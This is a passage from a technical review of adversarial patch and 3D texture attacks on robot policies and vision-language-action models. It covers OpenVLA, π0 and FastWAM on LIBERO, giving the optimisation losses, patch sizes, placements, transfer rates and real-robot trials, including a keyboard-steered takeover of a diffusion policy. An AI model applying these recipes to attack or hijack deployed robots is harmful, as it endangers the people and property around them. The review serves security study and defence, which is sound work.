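Yin and colleagues designed an attack to let a person steer the robot, whereas most of the attacks so far aimed to make it fail. The attacker prepares four patches, each biasing the policy's planned movement in one direction, and switches between them with a keyboard while the robot runs.

The loss for direction $c$ rewards movement along the chosen axis, averaged over many training images:

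$$L_c = -\,s_c\;\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat a_{t,\,d_c}(o, \delta_c)\Big].$$

Here $\hat a_{t,d_c}$ is the planned movement at step $t$ along axis $d_c$, $s_c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two directions on that axis, $H$ is the number of planned steps, and $\delta_c$ is the patch added to image $o$. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Yin and colleagues backpropagated through the sampler. This was practical because they used a fast version with few steps and did all the optimisation beforehand, in about ten minutes per patch.

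The team tested four tasks: Push-T, a simulated delivery drone, a simulated indoor robot and a real wheeled robot in a corridor. For each task they trained three policies, one with a standard diffusion sampler, one with a faster deterministic sampler and one with flow matching, which many VLAs also use. They measured how often a patch shifted the planned movement in the intended direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

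On Push-T, the rate was about 99% for all three policies, including one that used 100 denoising steps. On the real robot's images, it was 97% for flow matching and about 75% for the other two. In simulated navigation, it was 66% to 70%.

Human operators nevertheless succeeded in all 160 attempts to get the robot to a target that the policy had never learned to reach. Four researchers each made ten attempts per task. With 40 successes out of 40, the true success rate for each task is probably above 91%. The patches often pushed the robot the wrong way, but the operators could see where it was going and correct it.

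Yin and colleagues compared this with a more conventional targeted attack, which failed in all 160 attempts. That attack moves the goal in the image, records the policy's actions and optimises a patch to reproduce them. But the Push-T policy had learned a single goal and planned nearly the same movements wherever the goal appeared, so the recorded actions were not useful targets. The attack is therefore a weak baseline for judging the takeover method.

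A better comparison used the same four directional patches with and without corrections. On Push-T, the pusher soon drifted sideways when the operator used one patch throughout, but the drift stayed small when the operator could switch patches. Much of the control therefore came from the human operator.

The "physical" result came from a real robot in a corridor, but the patches were digital. The attacker's software added them to the centre of each camera frame before the frame reached the policy. The study's comparison table lists the attack as physically realisable, but its discussion of limitations leaves physical patches to future work. As with other digital attacks, the patches would matter most if the attacker could control the camera but not command the robot directly.

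The patches were also large, each covering 25% of the image, although they could change each pixel by only a quarter of the brightness range. On Push-T, a patch covering 11% let the operator steer but made the task difficult, and one covering 2.8% was too weak to steer with. For the example camera in the previous section, a flat print facing the lens from 1 m away would have to be 58 cm wide to fill a quarter of the image.

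The patch's position in the image also matters. Patches covering 11% of the image and meant to push right caused an average shift of 97 pixels when placed at the centre, 120 at the right edge and 6 in the top left corner. A printed patch fixed to a wall or a table would move across a mobile robot's image as the robot drove, so its effect would probably vary.

Push-T is the only manipulation task of the four, and it has no gripper. The robot pushes a block around a plane, so patches for four directions are enough to control it. To take over an arm that grasps, an attacker would also need patches for height, rotation and closing the fingers, and none of these studies tested this.

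A printed patch can't change when an operator presses a key, so it is closer to the condition in which the operator kept the same patch and the pusher drifted. That drift may be enough to spoil a task but not to make the robot carry out a different one. None of these three studies printed a pattern.

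## Patches against vision-language-action and world action models

Developers of large robot policies usually fine-tune public models for a particular robot. An attacker can therefore prepare a patch using a public model, and the patch may also work against a private policy. Much of the research on patches against VLAs and WAMs examines how often this happens.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which an arm follows written instructions on a tabletop. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite moves the same objects to different places, so the robot may have to find the one black bowl between two other dishes and put it on a plate. The Object suite changes the objects, the Goal suite changes what the robot should do, and the Long suite combines several steps in one task. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations, run each task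 10 to 50 times and average the success rates of the four suites.

Four victim models recur in these studies. OpenVLA uses one camera and produces actions one number at a time. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of it with a better fine-tuning recipe and a second camera on the wrist. π0 is a VLA that generates actions by flow matching, and FastWAM is a world action model.

### Pushing the action to the far end of its range

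OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It picks each number from 256 bins, and neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007. An attack that only makes the model pick a wrong bin may shift it to a neighbouring one, which barely changes the arm's movement.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore rewarded large errors. For each number $i$, their program finds the end of the permitted range that lies farther from the correct value and calls it $y_i^{\text{far}}$. It then minimises

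$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \Big(\sum_b p_{i,b}\,y_b - y_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2,$$

where $p_{i,b}$ is the probability that the model gives to bin $b$ and $y_b$ is the bin's value. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the patch pulls the prediction towards −1. They call this the untargeted action discrepancy attack, or UADA. A second loss turns the arm's direction of travel away from the correct one, and a third holds chosen numbers at a fixed value.

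Without a patch, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the LIBERO tasks. A patch of random noise left it at 71.7%, and a UADA patch aimed at the three position numbers reduced it to zero. The special loss wasn't needed for this, because a plain misclassification loss also left less than 1%. It did help when the team optimised patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots and then tested them on the LIBERO versions. Success was 21% to 26% with the plain loss and 0% to 3% with UADA. (The paper calls this second condition "physical", as some later papers do, but nobody printed anything for it and the tests ran in simulation.)

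The fixed-value attack gives some idea of which parts of a movement matter. In the simulation-trained condition, patches that held any one of the three position values at zero left task success below 1%. Holding the rotation about one horizontal axis at zero left task success at 32%, probably because many tasks hardly use that rotation.

Wang and colleagues also tested a UADA patch on a real UR10e arm with a fixed camera, in 100 trials of three tasks, and report an attack success rate above 43%. For these trials, they give no failure rate for the same robot without a patch or with a random one. OpenVLA fails almost a quarter of the LIBERO tasks even without an attack, so the pattern may not have caused all of the failures on the real arm.

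### Disturbing the features inside the model

UADA needs gradients through the whole model, and its loss assumes OpenVLA's bins. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack only the encoders. A VLA's image encoder cuts the picture into $N$ squares and turns each into a vector $p_i$, and its language encoder turns each word of the instruction into a vector $w_j$. If $p'_i$ are the image vectors with the patch in view, the program maximises $0.8\,L_1 + 0.2\,L_2$, where

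$$L_1 = -\frac1N\sum_i \log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau}}, \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|.$$

$M$ is the number of words and $\tau$ is a constant. $L_1$ is large when a square resembles the other squares at least as much as it resembles its own clean version. $L_2$ measures how much the match between picture and words has changed.

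| Victim, average of four LIBERO suites | No patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% |

The method is "model-agnostic" in that the same procedure works on each model, but Xu and colleagues still made a new patch for each victim model using that model's own encoder. For the two models with a wrist camera, they pasted a different patch into each camera's image, which a single printed patch could not reproduce.

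Random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 percentage points here but by only 5 in Wang and colleagues' tests, although both teams used noise patches of 50 by 50 pixels. Wang and colleagues chose positions that did not cover the objects or the robot, so patch position probably explains much of the difference. A random-patch control is only useful if it is in exactly the same position as the optimised patch.

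Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder to produce the same features with and without patches. The fine-tuned model completed 73% of the tasks both with no patch and with random noise in view, but only 34% with a newly optimised patch. The training apparently made the model robust to unfamiliar patterns in general, but it only partly protected the model against patterns optimised to mislead it.

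The optimised patches from both teams look like the joints of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which is visible in nearly every training image from a fixed camera. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) exploits this by suppressing the features of the real arm and producing patches with visible joints and grippers, which the policy may process as the robot's own body.

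*When Robots Obey the Patch* treats the resemblance as a flaw, a sign that the patch has overfitted to one model. Its method, UPA-RFAS, optimises the patch on one model in order to use it on others. The loss is

$$J = \|\Delta z\|_1 + 10\,L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{sem}}.$$

$\Delta z$ is the change that the patch causes in the image features, and $L_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive term much like $L_1$ above. $L_{\text{att}}$ favours patches that increase attention from the instruction's most important words to the patch, and $L_{\text{sem}}$ moves the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and away from the actual instruction. During optimisation, the program also adds faint noise to each image to counteract the patch, so that only robust effects survive.

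A patch made on OpenVLA reduced the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model from 98.3% to 5.8%, while a patch made with the best earlier loss reduced it to 41.3%. On π0, which shares much less with OpenVLA, success fell only from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% with a patch made on the model trained on real recordings. The transfer experiments did not test a random patch. Random noise lowered π0's success by about five points in Xu and colleagues' tests, so most of this small drop could come from having any patch in view.

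The two feature terms, the simplest parts of the loss, seem to account for nearly all of the patch's effect. In one transfer test, the success rate was 61.5% under the full method. Removing the attention term, the phrase term or the opposing noise raised it by at most two points, which could be due to chance with 400 trials. Removing both feature terms raised it to 85.8%. On a real robot, every attempt at three tasks failed with the patch, but the test used only three repetitions and no control patch.

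### Spoiling the first step of denoising

Tests with simpler perturbations had suggested that flow-matching VLAs resist attack better than OpenVLA does. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that the earlier attacks had ignored how these models produce an action. π0 starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and takes ten steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity $v_\theta$ from the half-finished action and the images $o$, and the action moves a tenth of the way along it. DRIFT maximises the change in the first velocity alone:

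$$L = \mathbb{E}_o\,\big\|v_\theta(\epsilon, o^+) - v_\theta(\epsilon, o)\big\|^2,$$

where $o^+$ includes the patch. The patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, at the bottom where the gripper appears.

Tae and Lee measured the percentage of normally completed tasks that failed when a patch was added. On π0, which completes 95% of the tasks without a patch, DRIFT caused 99.8% of these to fail. A random patch of the same size caused 3.7% to fail, UADA 13.2%, and Xu and colleagues' method 25.3%, even with a patch four times the area. On π0.5, the successor to π0, DRIFT needed the larger patch to reach 99.3%, compared with 6.5% for a random one. Random patches caused so few failures that the optimisation was clearly responsible for DRIFT's results.

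Attacking more steps made the patch less effective. When the loss covered the first three steps, the patch caused 77.5% of the tasks to fail. Tae and Lee found that the gradients for early and late steps partly oppose each other (the cosine between the first and last is about −0.35), so summing them cancels some of the signal. A standard method for reconciling conflicting gradients restored the full effectiveness of the three-step and five-step attacks. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacking one step was not enough against their diffusion policy, but their attack was meant to push the robot in a chosen direction, while DRIFT only has to make it fail.

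In five recorded episodes, the robot without the patch first closed its gripper around step 46, at the bowl. With the patch in view, it closed the gripper within seven steps and then moved around with it shut. Its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

The patch was digital, and Tae and Lee pasted it into each wrist image at the same place. They estimate that a real one would be a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide on the gripper. Unlike a print on the table, the sticker would move with the wrist camera and stay at the same point in the image, which would help the attack, but the attacker would have to touch the robot. Ordinary image compression weakened the attack. At JPEG quality 50, the attack broke at most 12% of the tasks in three of the suites, though an attacker who allowed for the compression recovered part of the effect.

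Two attacks on world action models also target internal features. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses six frames from one task to optimise a patch that maximises the change in a public video encoder's output. The patch, pasted in the corner of the image, reduced FastWAM's success on LIBERO from 97.7% to zero. *PASA-KV* (2026) probes which layers pass visual information to the action-generating part of the model, then optimises a patch against the attention keys and values in those layers.

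### One patch, laid under the object

All of these attacks paste a patch into the image. Liu and colleagues instead place theirs in the simulated scene as a 25 cm square lying flat on the table, with the projection and occlusion described earlier. During optimisation, they always placed it beneath the first movable object mentioned in the instruction.

The victim during optimisation was FastWAM. Its action-generating part holds 32 vectors just before it turns them into a chunk of 32 actions. If $H_c$ stands for these vectors with a clean scene and $H_p$ with the patch, the program maximises one of two distances:

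$$D_R = \frac{\text{RMS}(H_p - H_c)}{\text{RMS}(H_c)}, \qquad D_C = 1 - \cos(H_p, H_c),$$

where RMS is the root mean square. If the patch doubles the length of the vectors without turning them, $D_R$ is 1 and $D_C$ is zero. If it turns them by 60° without changing their length, $D_R$ is again 1 and $D_C$ is 0.5. Neither distance prescribes a particular wrong movement, so one patch can serve tasks that need quite different actions.

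Liu and colleagues optimised one patch for each distance, over 8,000 updates on the ten tasks of the Long suite. They tested both patches, unchanged, on all four suites and five policies, with 400 trials per policy and condition. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are two other world action models. For comparison, they retrained earlier attacks, including the DRIFT loss, on FastWAM with the same patch size and position.

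| Policy | No patch | Random patch | DRIFT loss | $D_R$ patch | $D_C$ patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 55.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 34.8% | 24.3% | 26.0% |

The attack did more damage to π0, which it had never used, than to FastWAM. The choice of distance made no clear difference on any policy.

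The random patch, a meaningless coloured square under the object, lowered FastWAM's success rate by 33 points, more than half the drop caused by the $D_R$ patch. It lowered LaWAM's by under 7 points out of 57. The optimisation therefore explains most of the damage to the other four policies, while an unfamiliar pattern under the target was enough to disrupt FastWAM easily. On the Spatial suite, the optimisation may have added nothing for FastWAM, which succeeded in 55 of 100 trials with the random patch, 58 with the $D_R$ patch and 49 with the $D_C$ patch. On the Object suite, it had a large effect, as FastWAM succeeded 69 times with the random patch, 10 with the $D_R$ patch and 8 with the $D_C$ patch.

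The patch in these trials is only an image. It has no thickness for the gripper to hit and doesn't change the object's shape, weight or friction, so the object is as easy to hold as it was without the patch.

#### Moving the patch

The same patches were much weaker elsewhere on the tabletop. The table below gives success rates with the $D_R$ patch at three fixed positions and under the object.

| Policy | Lower left | Centre | Lower right | Under the object |
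|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 76.0% | 77.8% | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 84.3% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.3% | 76.8% | 88.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 86.3% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 72.8% | 50.0% | 77.0% | 24.3% |

For FastWAM, even a random patch under the object (62.3%) did more harm than the optimised patch anywhere else. One likely reason is that a patch under the object fills more and more of the wrist camera's view as the gripper descends, when small errors matter most. A patch at the edge of the table may have left the view by then.

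The patch may also work better under an object because the program optimised it only for that position. This effect can be strong. When Lu and colleagues moved their corner patch, unchanged, to any of the other three corners of the fixed camera's image, FastWAM succeeded 93.5% to 95% of the time, about as often as with random noise there. New patches optimised for each corner brought success back to zero. Liu and colleagues don't report patches optimised for their other table positions, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from being under the object and how much from testing the patch where it was optimised.

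(*When Robots Obey the Patch* reports the opposite on its real robot, where the patch worked in different positions. Its program had varied the position at random during optimisation, though that observation rests on three trials.)

An attacker could also use the model itself to choose the patch's position. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the designers of UADA, do this in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They place the patch where the model's attention maps point for the given instruction, optimise it on only the first part of a task, and leave it unchanged for the rest.

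#### Choosing which object the robot fails on

Since the effect depends so much on position, an attacker can choose a target by where they place the patch. Six tasks in the Long suite involve two movable objects. Liu and colleagues moved the same patch from under the first object to under the second and ran each task ten times on each policy. The policies completed the task in only 10 of 300 trials with the $D_R$ patch and 7 with the $D_C$ patch, compared with 33 for the DRIFT loss, the best of the earlier methods.

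In 253 of the 290 failures with the $D_R$ patch (87%), the robot had handled the first object correctly. The share was above 87% for four of the policies but only 63% for π0, so the patch often disrupted π0's handling of the first object too. In the videos, most failures happened while the robot was handling the second object.

This is good evidence that the patch's effect is mostly local. It is weaker evidence about the effect of optimising the patch, because the test did not include a random patch under the second object. On the Long suite as a whole, a random patch under the first object had already cut FastWAM's success to 42% and π0's to 44%. An attacker can also use the patch only to choose which object the robot fails on, not what the robot does instead.

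Liu and colleagues printed both patches and report that each disrupted a real robot's manipulation tasks. The main text gives no trial counts or success rates and refers to a supplement for details. The strong figures above therefore all come from simulation, where the patch's colours are reproduced perfectly and the patch lies in exactly the intended position.

### Why a patch for one policy can work on another

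The studies differ on how well patches transfer. The table lists some of their LIBERO results as average success rates. The rates for the π0 patch are converted from the share of tasks lost.

| Patch made on | Tested on | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | not tested | 6% | *When Robots Obey the Patch* |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 92% | not tested | 86% | *When Robots Obey the Patch* |
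| OpenVLA | FastWAM | 98% | 81% | 77% | Lu and colleagues |
| π0 | π0.5 | 97% | 91% | 89% | Tae and Lee |
| Public video encoder | DreamWAM | 98% | 85% | 1% | Lu and colleagues |
| FastWAM | π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% | Liu and colleagues |
| FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% | Liu and colleagues |

Shared components explain the first and fifth rows. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, and fine-tuning changed its visual processing only to a limited extent. FastWAM and DreamWAM, another world action model, use the same public encoder, so a patch that corrupts the encoder's output disrupts both models. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes the same threat for any policy fine-tuned from a public VLA. An attacker may not even need a robot policy, because *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on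 VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) makes patches using only the public vision-language model on which a VLA is built. It finds that these patches work best when the VLA has kept that model's visual features and predicts actions directly from them.

Lu and colleagues examined how a patch in one corner can disrupt the features of a whole scene. Less than 1% of the change in features, measured by squared magnitude, lay outside the patch's area before the encoder's attention layer, but 71% did after it. For a random patch, the figure stayed at about 1%. The optimised patch also shifted the features in nearly the same direction in every scene, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.98 to the average shift on the source task. This would explain why six frames from one task were enough to attack forty tasks.

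Models without a common ancestor may still arrive at similar features. *When Robots Obey the Patch* fitted a linear map $A$ from one model's features to another's and found that it explained 65% of the variation. If the map were good enough, a shift $\Delta z$ in the first model would guarantee a shift $\Delta g$ in the second:

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon.$$

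Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map scales any vector, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the part of the change that the map does not capture. The guarantee is weak in practice. With thousands of feature dimensions, $\sigma_{\min}$ may be close to zero, and a map that leaves 35% of the variation unexplained may have a large $\varepsilon$. A shift in features also does not necessarily make a robot fail.

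None of this explains why a π0 patch hardly affects π0.5, its direct successor, while a FastWAM patch severely impairs π0. Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the loss isn't the main reason. When they retrained a patch with the DRIFT loss on FastWAM under their own conditions, it transferred well, leaving π0 at 35% and the other three policies at 45% to 56%. Their patch was much larger than a gripper sticker, lay in view of both cameras and had to work from many viewpoints in ten different tasks. A pattern that works across those viewpoints and tasks probably depends less on the peculiarities of one network.

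The benchmark may also overstate how well patches transfer between policies. Policies fine-tuned for LIBERO learn from the same demonstrations, with the same simulated arm and bare tables, so they may share weaknesses that come from the data. Policies that two companies trained on their own robots would have less in common. Testing the patches on policies with separate training data, and comparing them with random patches in the same place, would show how much this matters.

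### How large and how visible the patches are

Xu and colleagues and UPA-RFAS both use a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. For the example camera used earlier, that is equivalent to a sheet 26 cm wide, facing the lens from 1 m away. Liu and colleagues use a 25 cm square, which is about as big as a dinner plate and sticks out on all sides from under a bowl. Lu and colleagues report that their patch covers 6.5% of the input, but the input joins two camera images side by side, so the patch covers 13% of the image it appears in.

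Patches weaken quickly as they shrink. With UPA-RFAS, task success on OpenVLA-OFT was 80% for patches covering 3% of the image, 62% at 5% and 21% at 10%. Lu and colleagues found a much sharper threshold on FastWAM, where task success was 66% with a patch covering 3.4% of the input and 4% with one covering 4.0%. Random patches of the same two sizes left it near 90%. A patch printed slightly too small, or partly covered by the arm, could therefore lose most of its effect.

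None of these attacks is designed to be inconspicuous. Most allow any colour, and the patches look like bright noise or scraps of machinery. Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could differ from plain grey and found another threshold. The patch made at most 8% of the tasks fail when the limit was 5% of the brightness range, and 97% when it was 10%. A patch in shades of grey needed about twice the range but blended into the dark gripper. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. A person would still see such a patch on the table, but might mistake it for a sticker or a place mat and leave it there.

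## Adversarial textures on objects and tabletops

A flat patch is barely visible to a camera looking along the table, and objects standing on the patch hide part of it. An adversarial texture can reduce these problems by covering a surface that the robot will almost always see, such as the outside of a bottle or most of the tabletop. The texture changes only colours, so it can't cause a failure by making the object harder to hold.

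### A bottle that draws the gripper

Lee and colleagues attacked a simulated gripper that had one wrist camera and had to reach a can of tomato soup. They optimised a texture for a mustard bottle in the same scene so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead.

Their loss has two parts. The pose loss depends on where the policy's next action would take the gripper. If $p$ is that position, $v$ the direction in which the gripper would then point, and $q$ the position of the bottle,

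$$L_{\text{pose}} = 1 - \cos(v,\, q-p) + 0.1\,\|q-p\|.$$

The first part of this sum is 0 if the gripper points straight at the bottle and 1 if it points 90° away. Distance adds much less, only 0.05 at 50 cm if the program measures in metres. The loss therefore mainly favours textures that make the gripper turn towards the bottle.

The saliency loss uses a map $S$ of how strongly each part of the image influences the size of the action:

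$$L_{\text{sal}} = -\,\text{mean}(S_{\text{bottle}}) + \text{mean}(S_{\text{can}}).$$

This loss term falls as the policy relies more on the bottle and less on the can. The program adds it to the pose loss with a weight of 0.01 and, where the gradients of the two conflict, removes the opposing part.

Gradients reach the texture through the mixed rendering described earlier, which combines an ordinary renderer with a differentiable one. The program collects views by running the policy for ten steps at a time with the current texture in place, so the views reflect how the texture changes the robot's path. Over the five stages of the far-to-near schedule, the average starting distance falls from about 72 cm to 33 cm. The whole optimisation took about five hours on one graphics card.

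The texture drew the gripper to the bottle in 80.4% of episodes with both losses, 78.1% with the pose loss alone, and 73.8% with the saliency loss alone. The saliency loss does not specify where the gripper should go, so this policy apparently moves towards whatever its visual features respond to most.

#### Why attraction worked better than disruption

The attracting texture caused far more misses than the disruptive one described earlier (82% versus 15%), probably in part because it kept the bottle in view. Attraction also reinforces itself, because as the wrist camera approaches from 80 cm to 25 cm, the bottle's area in the image grows about tenfold and the pattern becomes clearer.

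The disruptive texture also serves as a control, because it came from the same program and covered the same bottle. It drew the gripper to the bottle in only 1 of 2,500 episodes, so strange colouring alone is not enough to attract the gripper. The attraction depends on what the program optimised the texture to do.

The attack worked best from far away. It drew the gripper in 97% of episodes that began 69 to 80 cm from the bottle and in 62% of those that began within 36 cm. The disruptive texture also caused the most misses at the farther distance (34%), so part of the difference may be that distant starts are harder for the policy anyway.

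The texture transferred fairly well to policies with other image networks. In that test, it attracted the original policy 79% of the time and three others 57% to 71%. Textures for a toy dog and a toy duck attracted the gripper in 60% and 63% of episodes.

### The same attack on a flat patch and on a solid object

To find out how much the third dimension matters, Lee and colleagues also optimised a pattern for the top of a thin slab, using the same renderer and losses. In the table, an angle of 0° means the camera faces the slab squarely.

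| Viewing angle | Drawn to flat patch | Drawn to solid object | Missed target, flat patch | Missed target, solid object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

The flat patch and the solid object were almost equally effective from straight on, but the patch lost its attraction much faster as the viewing angle increased. Geometry explains most of this difference. Averaged over angles from 70° to 90°, a flat surface shows only about 17% of its full area, whereas a cube never shows less than the area of one whole face. Apparent size can't be the only factor, because the solid object also lost more than half of its attraction. Oblique views may show parts of the texture that work less well.

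The flat patch was less of a failure if the attacker only wants the robot to miss. At the steepest angles, the robot missed its target in 44% of episodes, only 12 percentage points less often than with the solid object. In most of those misses it didn't go to the patch either. All the episodes began from positions where the unattacked policy could succeed, but the comparison doesn't include a slab with a plain or random pattern, so some of these misses might have happened with any coloured slab.

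#### Thirty trials per condition on a real robot

For the physical test, Lee and colleagues made a textured cube and a textured cylinder. They used a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, with a camera on its wrist. The target was the soup can in one environment and a cube-shaped object in the other. They ran 30 trials for each combination, from five starting poses and six object positions.

| Target | Adversarial object | Drawn to it, simulation | Drawn to it, real | Missed target, real |
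|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 72% | 60% | 73% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75% | 53% | 63% |

The attack clearly still worked on real objects, though with 30 trials, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The objects still drew the robot in 40% to 47% of trials when they moved during the task, and in 37% to 43% when other things hid 40% to 70% of the object.

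The real trials don't include plain objects of the same shape. This matters most for the cylinder, which had its highest rate when the target was a soup can, also cylindrical. A policy newly transferred from simulation might sometimes confuse the two even without an adversarial texture.

The task was also easier than grasping, because the robot never had to close its fingers or lift anything. A trial counted as a redirection if the gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object and no other object was closer. The results therefore show that a texture can control where an arm goes, but not whether the robot would drop the object after picking it up.

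### Textures on the objects that VLAs handle

Lee and colleagues put their texture on a decoy. Tex3D, by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that attacked diffusion policies), covers the object the robot has to pick up. The robot must approach that object anyway, so the texture doesn't need to attract the gripper to stay in view.

Tex3D also uses mixed rendering, and the images from the two renderers have to match closely. When Chen and colleagues did not align position and viewpoint, the task failure rate under attack fell from 88% to 66%, and without matched lighting it fell to 77%. Rendering the whole scene with the differentiable renderer took more than three times as long per step and was slightly less effective.

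The program gives each corner of the object's mesh one colour and blends the colours across the triangles between them, instead of adjusting every pixel of the texture. A mesh with 2,000 corners has 6,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 786,432 for a texture of 512 by 512 pixels. The resulting patterns are smoother and should depend less on the details of one network.

The untargeted version then maximises

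$$\sum_t w_t\,\big\|\pi(O_t^{\text{adv}}, \ell) - a_t^*\big\|_2,$$

averaged over several viewpoints, where $O_t^{\text{adv}}$ is the image at step $t$ with the texture in place, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_t^*$ the action that the policy takes with the ordinary object. The weight $w_t$ is larger when the image features are changing quickly. In one example, the listed weight is 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while the arm reaches, 0.90 during the grasp and 0.32 while it carries the object. Equal weights for all frames gave a failure rate of 82%, so the weighting added about six points.

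The next table gives success rates on LIBERO, averaged over the four suites and converted from the failure rates in the study.

| Policy | Ordinary texture | Random noise texture | Tex3D texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76% | 69% | 12% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 94% | 24% |
| π0 | 95% | 89% | 28% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 93% | 31% |

These controls are convincing. Random noise on the object lowered success by 2 to 7 points, and plain red, green, blue or yellow objects caused similarly small losses for the two OpenVLA models. An unfamiliar colour on the target evidently disturbs these policies much less than an unfamiliar square beneath it, which had cut some policies' success by 17 to 33 points.

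Chen and colleagues also report a targeted version, meant to steer the gripper towards a different place. It raised failure rates by another one to three points. The attacked actions ended up close to the prescribed ones, but the results don't include how far apart they were before the attack, or how often the gripper reached the alternative place. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the targeted version disrupts the robot's actions than that it controls where the gripper goes.

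#### Transfer and printed objects

Tex3D's textures transferred to other models better than most flat patches had. Textures made on OpenVLA caused π0 to fail 35% to 44% of the tasks in each suite and π0.5 to fail 28% to 37%. Textures transferred between π0 and π0.5 caused failure rates of 49% to 64%, whereas a small gripper patch made on π0 had hardly affected π0.5.

Changing the view weakened a flat patch more than a texture. The patch, which had made OpenVLA fail in every trial, caused failure in 67% of trials when the camera angle varied and 63% when the objects were rotated. The failure rate with the texture stayed between 81% and 88%.

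In a physical test, the team 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of objects for a Franka arm with a single colour camera, and ran 100 trials per task. The arm failed in about 67% of trials with the textured objects, 41% to 51% with a flat patch, and 50% to 57% with a flat patch optimised using EOT. This is one of the larger real-robot tests in this field. However, the comparison doesn't include a failure rate for the unmodified prints. All three figures would include ordinary failures, so they can be used to rank the attacks but not to measure how much harm each did.

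### One texture for ten tasks

A texture that works on one task may fail on another, because the instruction, the arm's path and the object's place in the image all change. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *UniTexture* that Tex3D needs a separate texture for each task. Their method makes one texture for a plate or a bowl and uses it for all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite.

The method first calibrates its differentiable renderer by adjusting the lights and surface shininess until a rendered plate with its normal texture matches the simulator's image. It then samples frames evenly from the ten tasks and updates the shared texture on each small batch. Over many batches, changes that strengthen the attack on one task but weaken it on another tend to cancel, leaving the parts of the pattern that work on most tasks.

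The attacker also chooses a direction, in this case straight up. For π0.5, which uses flow matching, the program takes a recorded chunk of actions $A$ and replaces every vertical command with the highest allowed value, +1. If $A^*$ is the edited chunk, $\epsilon$ random noise and $x_t = t\epsilon + (1-t)A^*$ a blend of the two, the program minimises

$$L = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[v(x_t, t, \tilde I, \ell)_{h,z} - (\epsilon - A^*)_{h,z}\big]^2,$$

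where $v$ is the velocity that the model predicts from the textured image $\tilde I$ and $z$ marks the vertical component. This is the model's own training loss, limited to vertical movement and aimed at a false demonstration. The targeted attack on diffusion policies worked in much the same way.

Each success rate in the table comes from 100 episodes. The last column gives the average change in the vertical command from what the policy would have output in the same state without the texture, as a percentage of the largest command.

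| Policy and suite | Object | No attack | Noise texture | UniTexture | Upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Plate | 84% | 80% | 53% | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Bowl | 84% | 53% | 25% | −2.4 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Plate | 80% | 67% | 58% | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Bowl | 80% | 62% | 29% | 2.5 |
| π0.5, Spatial | Plate | 99% | 97% | 33% | 10.6 |
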